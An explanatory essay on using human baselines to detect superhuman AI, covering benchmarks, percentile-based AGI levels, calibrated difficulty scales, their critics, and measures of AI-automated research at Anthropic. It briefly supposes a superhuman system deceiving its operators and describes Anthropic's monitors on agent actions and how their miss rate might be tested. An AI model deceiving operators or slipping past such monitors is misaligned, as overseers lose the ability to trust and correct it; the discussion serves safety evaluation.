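# Human baselines as a way to detect superhuman AI, and the problems with them

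## What a human baseline is and how AI came to be scored against people

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on a test that researchers also give to an AI system. It helps researchers interpret the system's score. For example, a score of 77% on a science exam is hard to interpret without knowing how scientists do on it. Under one proposal for monitoring AI, developers or governments would give AI systems and people the same tests, compare each system's score with the range of human scores, and treat a score above that range as a sign of superhuman ability. "Superhuman" here means better than people at a task, but the term is informative only when it is clear which people were tested, under what conditions, and how performance was measured.

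In September 2024, OpenAI announced o1, a language model that works through a problem at length before it answers. OpenAI tested it on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry that specialists wrote so that a web search would not give away the answers. According to OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the company recruited people with PhDs to answer the same questions, and o1 was the first model to beat them. It got 77.3% right on a single attempt. The PhDs got 69.7%, according to the table of human scores in the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI Capabilities to Human Expertise*. OpenAI added that o1 was better at some problems a PhD would be expected to solve, but that this did not make it more capable than a PhD in general.

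The overall score does little to settle whether such a result signals danger. o1 scored 92.8% in physics but 64.7% in chemistry, and whether it outscored human experts depends on which experts it is compared with. David Rein and colleagues, who created GPQA, had collected their own experts' answers, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) gives those experts' score on the Diamond questions as 81.2%. o1 scored below that, and OpenAI's o3 became the first model to exceed it a few months later. Sources disagree about what a third figure, 65%, measures. *GPQA Diamond Benchmark*, a results page from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, applies it to the 198 Diamond questions, while *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026) gives it as the experts' score on the full set of 448.

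### The basic terms

A *benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. GPQA Diamond, for example, is scored by the share of questions a test-taker gets right. The *reference group* is the people whose scores serve as the baseline. For o1, these were the PhDs OpenAI recruited. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, a framework from Google DeepMind (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), instead proposes a demographically representative sample of adults with at least an upper secondary education. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, is roughly AI that matches people across the full range of mental abilities.) *A Definition of AGI* uses a well-educated adult as its standard.

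The choice of people can change the result greatly. On GPQA Diamond, skilled people who had or were pursuing PhDs in other fields scored 21.9%, slightly less than blind guessing would earn, partly because the Diamond set keeps only questions that most such people had missed. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues that "human-level" has no well-defined reference point, because people differ in education, culture and access to tools, and nobody has agreed on which tasks to count or how to combine them. This seems right about the phrase alone, but the argument is much weaker against a claim that names the group, the test and the conditions.

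The *human range* is the spread of scores in a stated population, from weak performers to the best. On MATH, a set of competition problems, the published range runs from 40%, scored by one computer science PhD student, to 90%, scored by one three-time gold medalist at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

A *percentile* is the share of the reference group that a system outperforms. OpenAI put o1 in the 89th percentile on Codeforces, a competitive programming site. A version with extra programming training outperformed 93% of competitors there, but only reached the 49th percentile at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, where countries send their strongest school-age programmers. Burnell and colleagues treat the 99th percentile as matching almost anyone in the sample. They consider a stricter test, scoring at or above the best person, but note that it is hard to put error bars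 on a maximum. They also warn that no practical sample will capture the full scope of human ability.

A *ceiling* is the highest score a test can register, beyond which it cannot distinguish between test-takers. The top models have more or less reached the ceiling of GPQA Diamond. Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), another firm's leaderboard, lists the top two models at 95.45% and 95.20%. That is a gap of half a question, averaged over the two ways the firm poses each question. Vals AI no longer runs the test on new models.

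A *jagged profile* is a pattern of abilities far above people on some tasks and below them on others. In 2025 a Google system earned a gold-medal score at the Mathematical Olympiad, while the best model on a test of reading analog clocks scored 50.1%, compared with 90.1% for people. Jaggedness makes it harder to infer a model's other abilities from a high score. A person who can solve a PhD-level chemistry problem, as the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab points out, can almost certainly answer a common-sense question about time or space, but the same inference often fails for AI models.

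### From chess matches to language tests

The first famous comparisons between AI and people were matches. In May 1997 IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion, Garry Kasparov, over six games, and in March 2016 DeepMind's AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the best Go players alive, by four games to one. Each match used a single top player as the human baseline. Chess ratings have continued to distinguish stronger engines from weaker ones since then, because they are calculated from results against opponents and have no upper limit, whereas a fixed list of questions has a maximum score. The best engines are now rated about 3,700, and the best people a little above 2,800.

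A yearly contest using ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, began in 2010. A program had five guesses at which of 1,000 categories an image belonged to, and its error rate was the share of images for which all five were wrong. *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (2014) reports that the winning error rate fell from 28.2% in 2010 to 6.7% in 2014. The human error rate, 5.1%, came from one annotator, who trained on practice images and then labeled 1,500 test images with sample pictures of every category on screen. A second, less practiced annotator had an error rate of 12.0%.

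In February 2015, *Delving Deep into Rectifiers* (2015) reported an error of 4.94% from a combination of six neural networks and described this as the first published case of a machine surpassing people on the challenge. The margin was 0.16 percentage points, or two or three of the annotator's 1,500 images. If the field had used the second annotator as its baseline, machines would have passed it in 2013, when the winning entry's error was 11.7%. The networks could name species of bird that most people cannot, but they missed 49% of the letter openers, and the paper cautioned that its results did not mean machine vision was better than human vision in general. By 2017 the winning error was 2.25%, and the organizers retired the classification contest, as *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026) recounts.

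With Atari video games, the scale itself had a human built into it. In 2015 DeepMind reported a program that had learned 49 games from the screen and the score alone. For comparison, a professional games tester played the same games, and DeepMind converted each result as follows:

normalized score = 100 × (program − random play) / (tester − random play)

A score of zero therefore means the program played no better than if it had pressed buttons at random, and 100 means it matched the tester. DeepMind counted anything above 75, or three-quarters of the tester's margin over random play, as human-level, and the program reached that level in 29 games. Five years later another DeepMind program, Agent57, beat the human score on all 57 games of an enlarged set. By then researchers were more interested in how little practice a program needed.

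Language tests wore out faster. SQuAD, released in 2016, consisted of questions about Wikipedia passages, with crowd workers supplying the human score. In January 2018 systems from Alibaba and Microsoft edged past that score on exact matches. Stanford's researchers brought out a harder version with unanswerable questions mixed in, and models passed people on that one in 2019. SuperGLUE, a bundle of eight language tasks, appeared in 2019 because models had overtaken its predecessor, GLUE, within about a year. Its human score of 89.8 held until around the start of 2021. (Both human scores had flaws, which a later section takes up.)

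By this time, researchers usually moved on once a model passed the human mark. *AI Evaluation Should Work With Humans* (Kulveit, Leech and colleagues, 2026) describes the convention that a problem is considered solved once the best system, working alone, surpasses a human baseline. But a test can still distinguish between systems after one of them passes the baseline. When GPQA came out in late 2023, GPT-4 scored 39% on the Diamond questions. A model passed OpenAI's PhD baseline within a year, but the test continued to distinguish between systems for well over a year after that.

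### Three uses of a baseline

Human baselines are most often used to describe progress. Each year Stanford's AI Index charts the best model on a range of benchmarks as a percentage of the human baseline, so that 105% means a model did 5% better than people. This makes it easy to put different tests on one chart, but the human score limits how far above 100% a model can go, which matters for anyone looking for superhuman ability. If people get 94.9% of ImageNet images right, a perfect model scores 105.4%. On GPQA Diamond, where experts score 81.2%, the limit is about 123%. A line that flattens just above 100% may therefore reflect the limit of the test rather than of the model. Still, a mistake in a chart like this does little harm, and the next edition can correct it.

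Forecasts of when AI will overtake people depend heavily on the human baseline. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab sorts published human scores into tiers, from average people through domain experts to top performers, puts them on the same scale as the models, and extends the trend in model scores until it crosses each tier. Its first attempt, restricted to technical and scientific tests, projected that models would reach top performers by October 2027, with a 95% interval from May 2027 to March 2028. Most of the human tiers rested on two to four data points. A later version, *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* (2026), splits ability into four skills. On abstract puzzles, it projects that models will pass domain experts by spring 2027 and top performers by mid-2028. But four of its ten runs place the human tiers differently, and in those runs the best models are still below the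 average person on the puzzles. The model scores are identical in both sets of runs, so the difference comes from the estimates of human ability, which also change the projected dates.

Human baselines can also be used to trigger safety decisions, which is the use at the center of the monitoring proposal. In the system card for o1, a document on the model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI (2024) set out a risk scale from low to critical. The company could deploy a model only if it rated medium or below once safeguards were in place, and could develop it further only if it rated high or below. If a human baseline feeds into such a rating and the people in the reference group were tired, badly paid or from the wrong specialty, their scores will be too low and a harmless model may be rated dangerous. A baseline that is too high can lead a company to release a dangerous model, and the release can't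 be reversed if anyone can download the model's parameters.

A chart needs only the two scores, but a safety decision also assumes that the test measures the ability it claims to measure, which psychologists call construct validity, that the ability carries over from exam questions to real work, and that someone could use it to do harm. Melanie Mitchell, in *On Evaluating Cognitive Capabilities in Machines (and Other "Alien" Intelligences)*, explains that the first two assumptions can fail because the questions may have been in the training data or the model may exploit accidental patterns in them. In one of Mitchell's own experiments, with Martha Lewis, people and several GPT models solved letter puzzles of the type "if abc changes to abd, what happens to pqrs?" They then shuffled the order of the alphabet. People did about as well as before, but the models did substantially worse. Those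 models are old now, but the lesson about method still applies, because people and models would have looked equally able from the original scores alone.

For these reasons, the safety use needs the strongest evidence of the three, and ordinary practice falls far short of it. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks that combine images and text. Only 49 gave a human baseline, and only one stated how much time its participants had. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of chemical and biological capabilities, calls for developers to report the number of participants, their qualifications, how they were recruited and the conditions they worked under. Under the standard, developers who have no human comparison should explain why.

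### Late 2026, and three positions

As of late 2026, AI systems score above specialists on many closed-ended tests, where each question has one checkable answer, but below people on others. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra leads Artificial Analysis' GPQA Diamond ranking at 96.3%, about 15 points above the higher expert baseline. On a set of chemistry questions about knowledge relevant to weapons, the best model in the four-skill index scores 80.9% and the experts 43.3%. AI has also proved theorems that mathematicians had tried to prove for decades. But human experts still led on abstract puzzles in the four-skill index, which dates from the end of August. Epoch AI's *RIP Classic Reasoning Benchmarks. What's Next?* (2026) describes poor results on a more everyday task. In the spring, staff at this research group laid out the parts of a piece of IKEA furniture and asked models which step of the manual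 first used each part. The top models scored around 40% on the task, which people seem to finish in well under half an hour. Newer models may have closed some of that gap.

There are three positions in the debate over the monitoring proposal. One is to use the human range largely as it is. Burnell and colleagues offer the most developed version, which uses a large human sample, covers ten mental faculties from perception to social cognition, and gives a percentile for each. They built it to track progress toward AGI, so anyone who wants to use it as an alarm has to justify that use separately. They also say that such tests cannot replace trials of a system in the setting where it will work.

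Another approach is to build a better scale before comparing AI with people. Models eventually reach the top scores on any single test, so Epoch AI combines many tests into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index, which can compare models over longer periods. The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added people to that kind of scale and concluded that a single number could not describe both groups, because most people solve the puzzles but fail the science questions, while many models do the reverse. It switched to measuring four skills, and wants far better human data before anyone relies on the points where AI scores pass human ones.

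The remaining position, held by Kulveit and colleagues, is that evaluations should mainly measure how much more a person can achieve with the AI than without it. They argue that comparing an AI working alone with a person working alone steers the field toward replacing people, though they would keep standalone tests for quick screening. They apply the same argument to safety. An evaluation of whether a model could help someone design a bioweapon is already, in effect, a test of a person and an AI together, and they think that testing the AI alone would greatly underestimate the risk.

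## The case for tracking AI against the range of human ability

Supporters of the human range usually start from the fact that people are the only general intelligence anyone has studied. *A Definition of AGI* gives this as its reason for basing its "AGI Score", which runs from 0 to 100%, on human mental abilities. Researchers can't work out from first principles what a general intelligence should be able to do, but they can list what people do and check whether a machine can do it too.

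Human comparisons also make sense to people who don't study AI. A legislator may not know whether 96% on GPQA Diamond is alarming, but would understand a claim that a system plans better than 99 out of 100 adults. Romero, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026) argue in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* that such comparisons are critical for judging when AI could automate people's work and for informing policymakers and the public about risks, because everyone has some intuition about what people can and can't do.

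Perhaps the best safety argument for tracking AI against the human range is that people find a system harder to supervise once it is better than they are at the work they are checking. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Levels of AGI for Operationalizing Progress on the Path to AGI*, expect many of the most extreme risks to emerge once AI outperforms nearly everyone across a broad range of tasks. Such a system might, for example, deceive its operators while pursuing a badly specified goal. Comparing AI with people of different ability could show when it is approaching that level.

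The full range of human scores is more informative than the average. Suppose the average person scores 60% on a test and a model scores 75%. If nearly everyone scores between 55% and 65%, the model has beaten almost everybody. If scores are spread from 20% to 100%, a quarter of people may still score higher than the model. Romero and colleagues want evaluations to answer questions that require the full distribution, such as what level of logical reasoning 30% of people reach and whether AI has reached it. Human ability also changes much more slowly than AI does. They point out that a scale built from the scores of AI models has an unstable reference point, because new models replace old ones so quickly.

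### Percentile levels

Morris and colleagues, a group at Google DeepMind, wanted to describe the path to AGI as a series of stages instead of a single endpoint, partly so that policymakers would also notice the risks that come earlier. They rate a system on its performance, meaning how well it does a task, and on its generality, meaning how wide a range of tasks it can do. Above an entry level called "Emerging", they define performance by comparison with people:

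| Level | Required performance | Examples limited to a narrow set of tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Google Assistant, IBM's Watson |
| Expert | At least the 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly, the image generator DALL-E 2 |
| Virtuoso | At least the 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue, AlphaGo |
| Superhuman | Outperforms 100% of humans | AlphaFold, the chess engine Stockfish |

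"Skilled adults" are people who have the relevant skill, so a translation system would be compared only with people who know both languages. The top level is strict enough to exclude Deep Blue and AlphaGo, even though both had won matches against a top player. AlphaFold qualifies because it predicts the three-dimensional shapes of proteins better than the world's leading scientists.

The levels describe what a system can do at its best. Morris and colleagues rate DALL-E 2 as Expert because it makes better pictures than most people can draw, but add that it may only be Competent in practice, since most users don't know how to prompt it well. They also associate different risks with different levels. At the lower levels, they expect most harm to come from human actions such as misuse. They expect a general system at the Expert level to threaten jobs across many industries, and extreme risks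 to arise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels. They suggest that a test of AGI could include tasks matched to the danger levels in Anthropic's safety policy, so that capability ratings would be linked to specific safeguards.

But they did not propose such a test. They left open which tasks it should include and how many a system would have to pass, though they expected the proportion to be very high but probably below 100%, since no person is good at everything. It is easier to show that a system has not reached a level, because a tester only has to find tasks that people can typically do and the system can't.

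*From AGI to ASI* (2026) still uses these levels. It defines AGI as the Competent level across most cognitive tasks, which is roughly the ability of the median person. It notes that the first system to reach that level will already be superhuman at many tasks, because AI's strengths are so far ahead of its weaknesses.

### Google DeepMind's testing procedure

In March 2026, Burnell and colleagues described how to make such a comparison. Three of them, Meredith Ringel Morris, Allan Dafoe and Shane Legg, had also worked on the 2023 levels.

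They first divide cognition into ten faculties, based on research in psychology and neuroscience. Eight are building blocks: perception, generation (producing speech, text or actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowing and controlling one's own thinking) and executive functions such as planning. The other two, problem solving and social cognition, each draw on several of these. They hypothesize that a system with a significant weakness in any of the ten will probably fail at some real-world tasks that most people can do. The framework considers only what a system accomplishes, so the system may work nothing like a brain.

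Testers should measure each faculty with several tasks that isolate it, and keep those tasks private so they don't end up in training data. An independent party should audit the tasks and the results. Some tasks should test the limits of human ability, but others should be easy for people, since AI systems fail at some easy things. The tasks should also vary in format, such as multiple choice and open response, because quirks of a format can raise or lower scores for both people and machines.

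A large sample of people then does the same tasks, with the same instructions, worked examples, response format and tools. The sample should be representative to capture the full range of ability. However, Burnell and colleagues leave out people who have not finished upper secondary school (high school in the US), because real-world tasks draw on knowledge and skills that people usually develop by then.

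Giving people and AI systems the same tools is hard. A history quiz no longer tests memory if the system can search the web, but taking away its usual tools means testing a different system from the one people will use. Companies also often disclose too little about their products for outsiders to separate the model from the rest of the system. Burnell and colleagues prefer to test the whole system and give human participants at least the same tools.

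The last step is to compute a percentile for each faculty. A memory percentile, for example, requires one overall score for each person and each system. Testers could average the results from the memory tasks or use item response theory, a statistical method that estimates the test-takers' abilities and the difficulty of the questions together. Either way, the percentile needs error bars, because the tasks may be too similar to one another or may fail to isolate memory, and the same model can give very different answers to the same question.

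The ten percentiles make up a *cognitive profile*, and the paper describes three hypothetical ones:

- A system is below the human median in at least one faculty. It will probably struggle with some real-world tasks, however good it is at others.
- A system is above the median in all ten. It can match at least half of the sample in every faculty, and will probably do well in many real-world settings.
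- A system is at the 99th percentile in all ten. It can match almost anyone in the sample in any faculty.

Any practical sample will miss some of the range of human ability, so Burnell and colleagues call for further scrutiny before anyone draws conclusions from even the 99th-percentile profile. The best score in the sample would be a less reliable standard, because it belongs to one person, who may have been exceptionally able or just lucky that day, and because it tends to rise as the sample grows. A percentile depends on many people's scores, so its uncertainty is easier to estimate. The paper is not quite consistent about this, because the caption to its picture of the strongest profile describes a system above the sample maximum.

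Requiring strength in all ten faculties makes sense for tracking AGI, but it would be a poor way to detect danger. A system at the 99th percentile in planning and social cognition could still have the weakest of the three profiles if it was bad at perception. Anyone monitoring for danger would have to track each faculty separately.

The choice of comparison group matters too. In 2023 the comparison was with people who had the relevant skill, but in 2026 it is with educated adults in general. Far fewer than one adult in a hundred is an organic chemist, so a system could reach the 99th percentile on organic chemistry questions even if every chemist in the sample outscored it. This matters less for abilities such as attention, which nearly everyone uses. For specialist knowledge, which the framework counts as part of memory, the 2023 comparison would be much more useful as a warning.

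Many of the necessary tests did not exist when the framework came out. Burnell and colleagues judged existing benchmarks insufficient, partly because many of the good ones are public. They also announced a contest with $200,000 in prizes for new tests of learning, metacognition, attention, executive functions and social cognition, the five faculties with the largest gaps.

### An official version

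Governments already have a simpler set of scales. In June 2025 the OECD, an intergovernmental organization of mostly wealthy countries, published a trial version of its *AI Capability Indicators*. They describe five levels of ability in each of nine domains, from language to robotics. On the social interaction scale, a level 2 system can recognize individuals and apply past experience to recurring problems, while a level 4 system could attract a waiter's attention or judge when to interrupt a group.

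The OECD put OpenAI's GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction and the leading language models at about level 3 for language. Newer models have replaced the ones it rated, so some of these levels are probably out of date. The ratings can also involve a lot of judgment. On the problem-solving scale, language models could take problems described in everyday words, a level 3 ability, but were so unreliable that the kinds of problems they could handle were closer to level 1. Officials can use the level descriptions to understand concretely what a system can do, but not to find out what share of people could do the same.

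### Scales with fixed levels

The OECD's experts assigned these levels by judgment, whereas a method called ADeLe (annotated demand levels) calculates a model's level from its answers to thousands of questions. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote a scoring guide for each of 18 kinds of demand that a question can make. Eleven are cognitive abilities such as logical reasoning, and five are areas of knowledge. The other two are how unusual the question is and its *volume*, which depends on how long a competent person would need to complete it. Each guide runs from 0, for no demand, to "5+", for level 5 or above.

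One example is a classic puzzle from child psychology. Sally puts a marble in a basket and leaves, Anne moves it to a box, and the child has to say where Sally will look when she comes back. This may be level 4 for understanding other minds but level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Volume is a separate scale because a test can be hard without requiring much ability. People and models will fail a question that requires ten correct simple additions more often than a question that requires one, even though the arithmetic is no harder.

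Zhou and colleagues had a language model apply the guides to 16,108 questions from 63 tasks, after checking that its ratings agreed with people's. They then gave the questions to 15 language models and plotted how each model's success rate fell as the demands rose. A model's ability on a scale is, roughly, the level at which it succeeds half the time. If a model has abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 on four scales and a question makes demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0, the model will probably fail, because its ability on the second scale is too low. A model's overall percentage on a benchmark doesn't show why it failed a particular question.

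The scales also help to predict results on new material. The ADeLe Team's 2026 essay, *ADeLe: Why It Matters and Why the AI Community Should Adopt It*, reports a test on tasks that the prediction program had not seen. Given one question that GPT-4o had answered correctly and one that it had got wrong, the program assigned a higher chance of success to the first 85% of the time. The figure was lower for weaker models, down to 73% for a small version of Meta's Llama, but still above the 50% expected from random guessing.

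The same ratings can show whether a benchmark measures what its name suggests. For 14 benchmarks, the ADeLe Team compared the abilities the designers claimed to measure with those the questions actually measured, then calculated what share of the abilities on either list appeared on both. SciBench had the highest share, at 40%, and nine of the 14 had zero. This is a problem for any human comparison, since a percentile for "reasoning" means little if the questions mostly test knowledge. It's also a good reason to rate the questions before giving them to anyone.

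The main advantage of ADeLe's levels for long-term monitoring is that they do not depend on which models exist. Many statistical methods, including item response theory as researchers usually apply it to AI, use a scale that changes when new models and benchmarks are added. The ADeLe Team argues that such methods work better for people, whose pattern of abilities is stable over time. But ADeLe's fixed levels were originally tied only roughly to human ability. The rule of thumb was that about a tenth as many people would reach each level as the one below it, and nobody had checked this against human test results.

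### Calibrating the levels to the world's population

Romero and colleagues tried to replace the rule of thumb with data. They define the level of a question as:

L = −log_B(p)

Here p is the share of the world's population that would answer correctly under exam conditions, and B is the *base*, the factor by which success gets rarer with each level. Equivalently, p = B^(−L). With a base of 10, one person in 10 would succeed at level 1, one in 100 at level 2 and one in 1,000 at level 3.

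To estimate the base for, say, knowledge, they took the questions on which no other demand was higher than the knowledge demand. They calculated how rare success was, on average, at each level, and then fitted a straight line to the logarithms of those figures. The slope of the line gives the base. If the rule of thumb were right, every base would be about 10, but the bases turned out to be very different:

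| Scale | Base | Share of people who would succeed at level 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Volume | 32 | About 1 in 33,000 |
| Attention | 17 | About 1 in 5,100 |
| Metacognition | 6.7 | About 1 in 300 |
| Knowledge | 5.1 | About 1 in 130 |
| Quantitative reasoning | 1.7 | About 1 in 5 |
| Spatial reasoning | 1.3 | About 1 in 2 |

On these figures, a model at level 3 in both attention and spatial reasoning would be exceptional by human standards in one and ordinary in the other. After adjusting for this, Romero and colleagues find that current AI is further ahead of people in knowledge than in other abilities.

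The table exaggerates some of the differences because it reflects only how steeply difficulty rises and leaves out where the fitted lines start. Knowledge questions start out harder than volume questions. With the starting points that Romero and colleagues report, success at level 3 is about 11 times rarer for volume than for knowledge, rather than 250 times. The scales still differ, but the "1 in 33,000" figure is best read as an illustration of the formula.

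The world's population includes babies and people with dementia, so it may also seem an odd reference group for a safety test. Romero and colleagues admit that including them makes "human level" easier for AI to reach. They answer that the population only fixes the units, much as the size of the Earth once fixed the length of the meter. Researchers can then place any group on the scale, such as educated adults or working chemists, and compare AI with that group. In that case, the units matter less than the quality of the measurements.

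### How far to trust the estimates

Nobody has given these questions to a random sample of the world's population, so language models estimate p. Romero and colleagues gave five models the text of each question, a description of a group that had taken it, and that group's success rate, then asked what share of people worldwide would succeed. In one question from an international exam for 15-year-olds, students had to calculate a man's walking speed from the length of his steps, and 19% got it right. The models had to adjust this figure to account for groups such as adults who have forgotten their algebra and people who never went to school.

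Romero and colleagues tested the models' judgment by giving them the success rate for part of a sample, such as its younger members or a single country, and asking for the rate in the whole sample, which was already known. On ICAR, a public set of reasoning puzzles, the models were off by an average of 3 to 4 percentage points. On TIMSS, an international math and science test for schoolchildren, they were off by 12 to 16 points.

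With no adjustment, using the smaller group's success rate as it stands gives an average error of 0.068 on ICAR and 0.129 on TIMSS. The models therefore removed a third to a half of the error on ICAR, but on TIMSS two of them were slightly better than no adjustment and the other three were worse. Their accuracy also varied by country. The correlation between estimated and actual success rates was about 0.59 in a group of mostly Western countries that included the US, England and Australia. It was about 0.02 in a group that included Singapore, Finland, Egypt and Indonesia, so the estimates there gave almost no indication of which questions were harder.

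Estimating results for the whole world requires more extrapolation than estimating them for the rest of a sample, and the models' estimates for the world varied widely. On the TIMSS questions, DeepSeek's estimates for the world differed from the schoolchildren's results by 9 percentage points on average, while those of the other four models differed by 43 to 45 points. The true figures are unknown, but these estimates can't all be close to them.

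Small errors matter most at the top of the scale, where a warning about superhuman AI would have to come from. If half the world can answer a question, an error of 3 percentage points hardly changes its level. But if only 1 person in 130 (about 0.8%) can answer it, an estimate 3 points too high moves it from level 3 to level 2 on the knowledge scale. The models may make smaller errors on hard questions, but the published averages don't show this either way.

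Hard questions are also scarce. Much of the human data comes from tests for schoolchildren, and easy questions often greatly outnumber hard ones. For understanding other minds, the fitted line slopes the wrong way, as if people did better on more demanding questions. Romero and colleagues attribute this to too few examples at levels 3 and 4. Large samples of people don't solve the problem. The UK Biobank study gave a short multiple-choice reasoning test to 168,415 adults. If only 1 in 33,000 people could solve a question, about five of those adults would know the answer, but tens of thousands would guess it correctly.

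The scale also stops too early to show when AI has passed everyone. ADeLe's scoring guides group everything from level 5 up into one category. But there are about 8.2 billion people, so by the formula, a task that only one of them could do would be at about level 6.6 for volume and level 14 for knowledge. To extend the guides, researchers would need much harder questions that aren't multiple-choice, and results from many people who can solve them.

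## The case for measuring AI some other way

Treating a human baseline as the mark to beat also influences what developers build. This is the central objection of Kulveit and colleagues, who call the habit the "Replacement Paradigm". Developers compete on the tests that get attention, and systems score well on those tests by doing a task instead of a person. Effort therefore goes into systems that substitute for people, even if nobody intends to replace anyone. Technology that complements workers tends to raise wages and create new kinds of work, while technology that substitutes for them can lower wages and increase inequality. Kulveit and colleagues fear that developing substitutes will ultimately leave humanity disempowered.

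Solo tests also neglect abilities that matter when someone uses the system. Most reward confident answers, so a model gains nothing by noticing that a request is ambiguous and asking what the person meant. Kulveit and colleagues cite work by Bansal and others, who found that the AI that is most accurate on its own can make for a worse team, because people struggle to predict how a very complex model will behave. In a study of creative work by Chen and Chan, non-experts came closer to expert quality when a language model gave feedback on their writing. When the model did the writing, experts did worse because they stuck too closely to its version.

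Under the monitoring proposal, a score meant to serve as a warning could become a goal for AI companies. OpenAI announced o1 partly by reporting that it had outscored PhDs, and a company could advertise a score at the 99th percentile in the same way. It is unclear how strongly such scores influence research, and Kulveit and colleagues themselves note that economic models of the direction of technology seldom account for leaderboards or publication norms. A regulator that kept its questions private and published no ranking would probably give companies much less incentive to pursue high scores.

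In the team tests that Kulveit and colleagues propose, evaluators would score the quality and speed of the work and the effects on the person, such as whether they learn anything and whether they trust the AI only when they should. Trials like this are slow and expensive, so developers would screen models with ordinary standalone tests, try out designs on simulated users, and save trials with real people mainly for systems close to release. Kulveit and colleagues would not let simulated users replace the real trials, because current ones probably underrepresent people's biases, tiredness and variety.

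The team test is clearly better for measuring misuse risk. It is less suited to detecting a system that might deceive its operators, the danger that Morris and colleagues associate with superhuman AI. A model might add little to a programmer's work because the programmer slows it down, yet still be able to do the whole job alone. Most of the warning about deceptive systems would therefore have to come from the standalone tests in the first tier.

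### Whether "human level" is a property at all

Kulveit and colleagues accept that an AI can be better than people at a task and object to making that the goal. *The Relativity of AGI* goes further and denies that "human-level intelligence" refers to anything definite. Its author, Angshul Majumdar, defines a system's generality as an average:

G = E[P(t, A, B)], over tasks t drawn from μ

Here A is the system and P is how well it does task t. B is its budget of computing power, memory, practice, time and tools, and μ is the task distribution, or how often each kind of task comes up. Calculating G requires choosing μ and B, and that choice can decide whether a system or a person scores higher. Suppose a system scores 90% on science questions and 30% on reading clocks, while a person scores 60% and 90%. If half the questions are about science and half are about clocks, the person averages 75%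 and the system 60%. If 80% are about science, the system averages 78% and the person 66%.

Majumdar argues that choosing a representative group of people would not solve this, because people aren't general either. They are adapted to a narrow range of tasks and fail at large-scale arithmetic that is easy for a machine. Majumdar also argues that a tiny change in the tasks can destroy a system's claim to generality if the system's performance collapses on the new ones. How much this matters depends on what counts as tiny. If scores run from 0 to 100%, replacing one task in a hundred moves the average by at most one point, which can only overturn a verdict that was already close. The argument is stronger if a tiny change means that the new tasks look like the old ones, as with the shuffled-alphabet puzzles that tripped up the GPT models.

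Majumdar also shows that no computer program can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is an AGI. This is much less of a problem for monitoring than it sounds, because an alarm only has to be right often enough about the systems that developers actually build. Similarly, no program can perfectly detect whether other programs will ever crash, but companies still find it worthwhile to test software.

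Majumdar concludes that unqualified claims about AGI are undefined rather than false, so evaluators can repair them by specifying what is missing. The procedure of Burnell and colleagues supplies much of this. It reports a separate percentile for each of the ten faculties, which avoids weighting them against one another, but testers still have to choose the tasks within each faculty.

### Measuring effects directly

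Someone who distrusts test scores can look instead at what AI is doing, starting with AI research. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes a possible end point called recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor without human help. For anyone worried about that, the speed of a company's research may be more informative than its models' test scores.

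Anthropic already has a safety threshold of this kind, which doesn't require testing people. According to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026), the threshold in the company's July 2026 policy has two conditions. First, Anthropic must observe or expect its models' capabilities to improve twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research. Second, the increase must plausibly come from AI automating research, not from more computing power or other inputs.

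In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which gives three measures intended to let outsiders follow that development: how much AI research is done by AI, how well the company oversees its AI agents, and how it divides its computing power. PyTorchKR's Korean summary, *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개* (2026), points out that the measures track how a company makes its models rather than what the models can do, and that other developers could publish the same figures.

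*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report from IT之家, describes how Anthropic calculated the share of its AI research that Claude leads. The company sampled about 15,000 tasks from work records, Slack messages and other documents from July and sorted them into 542 categories. Claude investigated how staff did each kind of task, and a separate Claude grader rated the level of automation from AL0 (no AI) to AL5 (AI works entirely by itself). At AL4, the AI does most of a task from a high-level instruction while people only supervise. In August Claude led about 26% of the work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at least a collaboration with AI, and none was fully autonomous.

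Having Claude grade Claude is not ideal, although a constant bias would not explain such a steep rise. The bigger limitation is that the share of work AI leads doesn't measure how much AI speeds up research. Suppose the AI-led tasks once took 26% of researchers' time and Claude now did them instantly. If nothing else changed, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). AI also helps with most of the remaining work, so the true gain could be much larger, but this measure can't show how large.

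The oversight figures are also hard to interpret. One monitor checks agents' actions before they take effect. In August it blocked about one in 47,000 of more than a billion actions, or over 20,000 in total. Another monitor reviews finished work. Each week it flags about 100,000 transcripts for a closer look and sends the 50 or so most urgent to people. A low rate of blocked actions could mean that the agents behave well or that the monitor misses bad actions. Finding out which requires planting bad actions and counting how many the monitor catches.

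Anthropic counted its use of computing power over one week in July. It cautioned that safety research generally needs less computing power than training a leading model, so the split doesn't directly show how much effort goes into safety.

### METR's assessment of Anthropic

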